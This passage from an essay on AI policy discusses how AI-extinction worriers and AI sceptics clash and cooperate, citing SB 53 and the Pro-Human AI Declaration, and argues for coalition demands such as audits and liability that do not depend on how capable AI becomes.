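Remmelt's plan for a campaign after a crash relies on people who don't believe in AGI. Some of them want nothing to do with people who do. When Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk, Bender and Hanna's *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) mocked his "descent into doomerism". On the other side, according to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, some people who fear extinction dismiss other critics of AI as Luddites, while others favour alliances of convenience.

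Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* identifies a deeper obstacle. Someone who thinks AI is fake may see no need to regulate it and instead wait for the bubble to burst. Some critics do think this way, but AI can do harm without being brilliant, because an employer can replace a worker with a worse system if it is cheap enough.

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025), who calls himself a sceptic, objects to the way advocates talk. He describes the people he meets at AGI conferences as sincere and well-meaning, but he thinks that calling today's models a few years from superintelligence encourages people to trust systems that break easily. He also thinks that agreeable words like "safety" hide disagreements, including over how much power AI companies should have. Advocates could meet part of his objection by describing what a particular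 system did wrong instead of what its successors might become.

The two camps have already worked together. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, calls for an "unlikely coalition" of people with different beliefs but a shared interest. Tran's examples are SB 53, which gave both camps something they wanted, and the defeat of the proposed ban on state AI laws. In 2026 an even wider group signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to Attack of the Fanboy, the signatories include the Writers Guild, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

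An alliance like this is most likely to survive a bust if its demands don't depend on how capable AI will become. Someone who expects superintelligence and someone who thinks chatbots are a con can both want companies to report accidents, submit to outside audits and pay for the damage they cause. But someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy has no reason to push for a treaty to prevent it.
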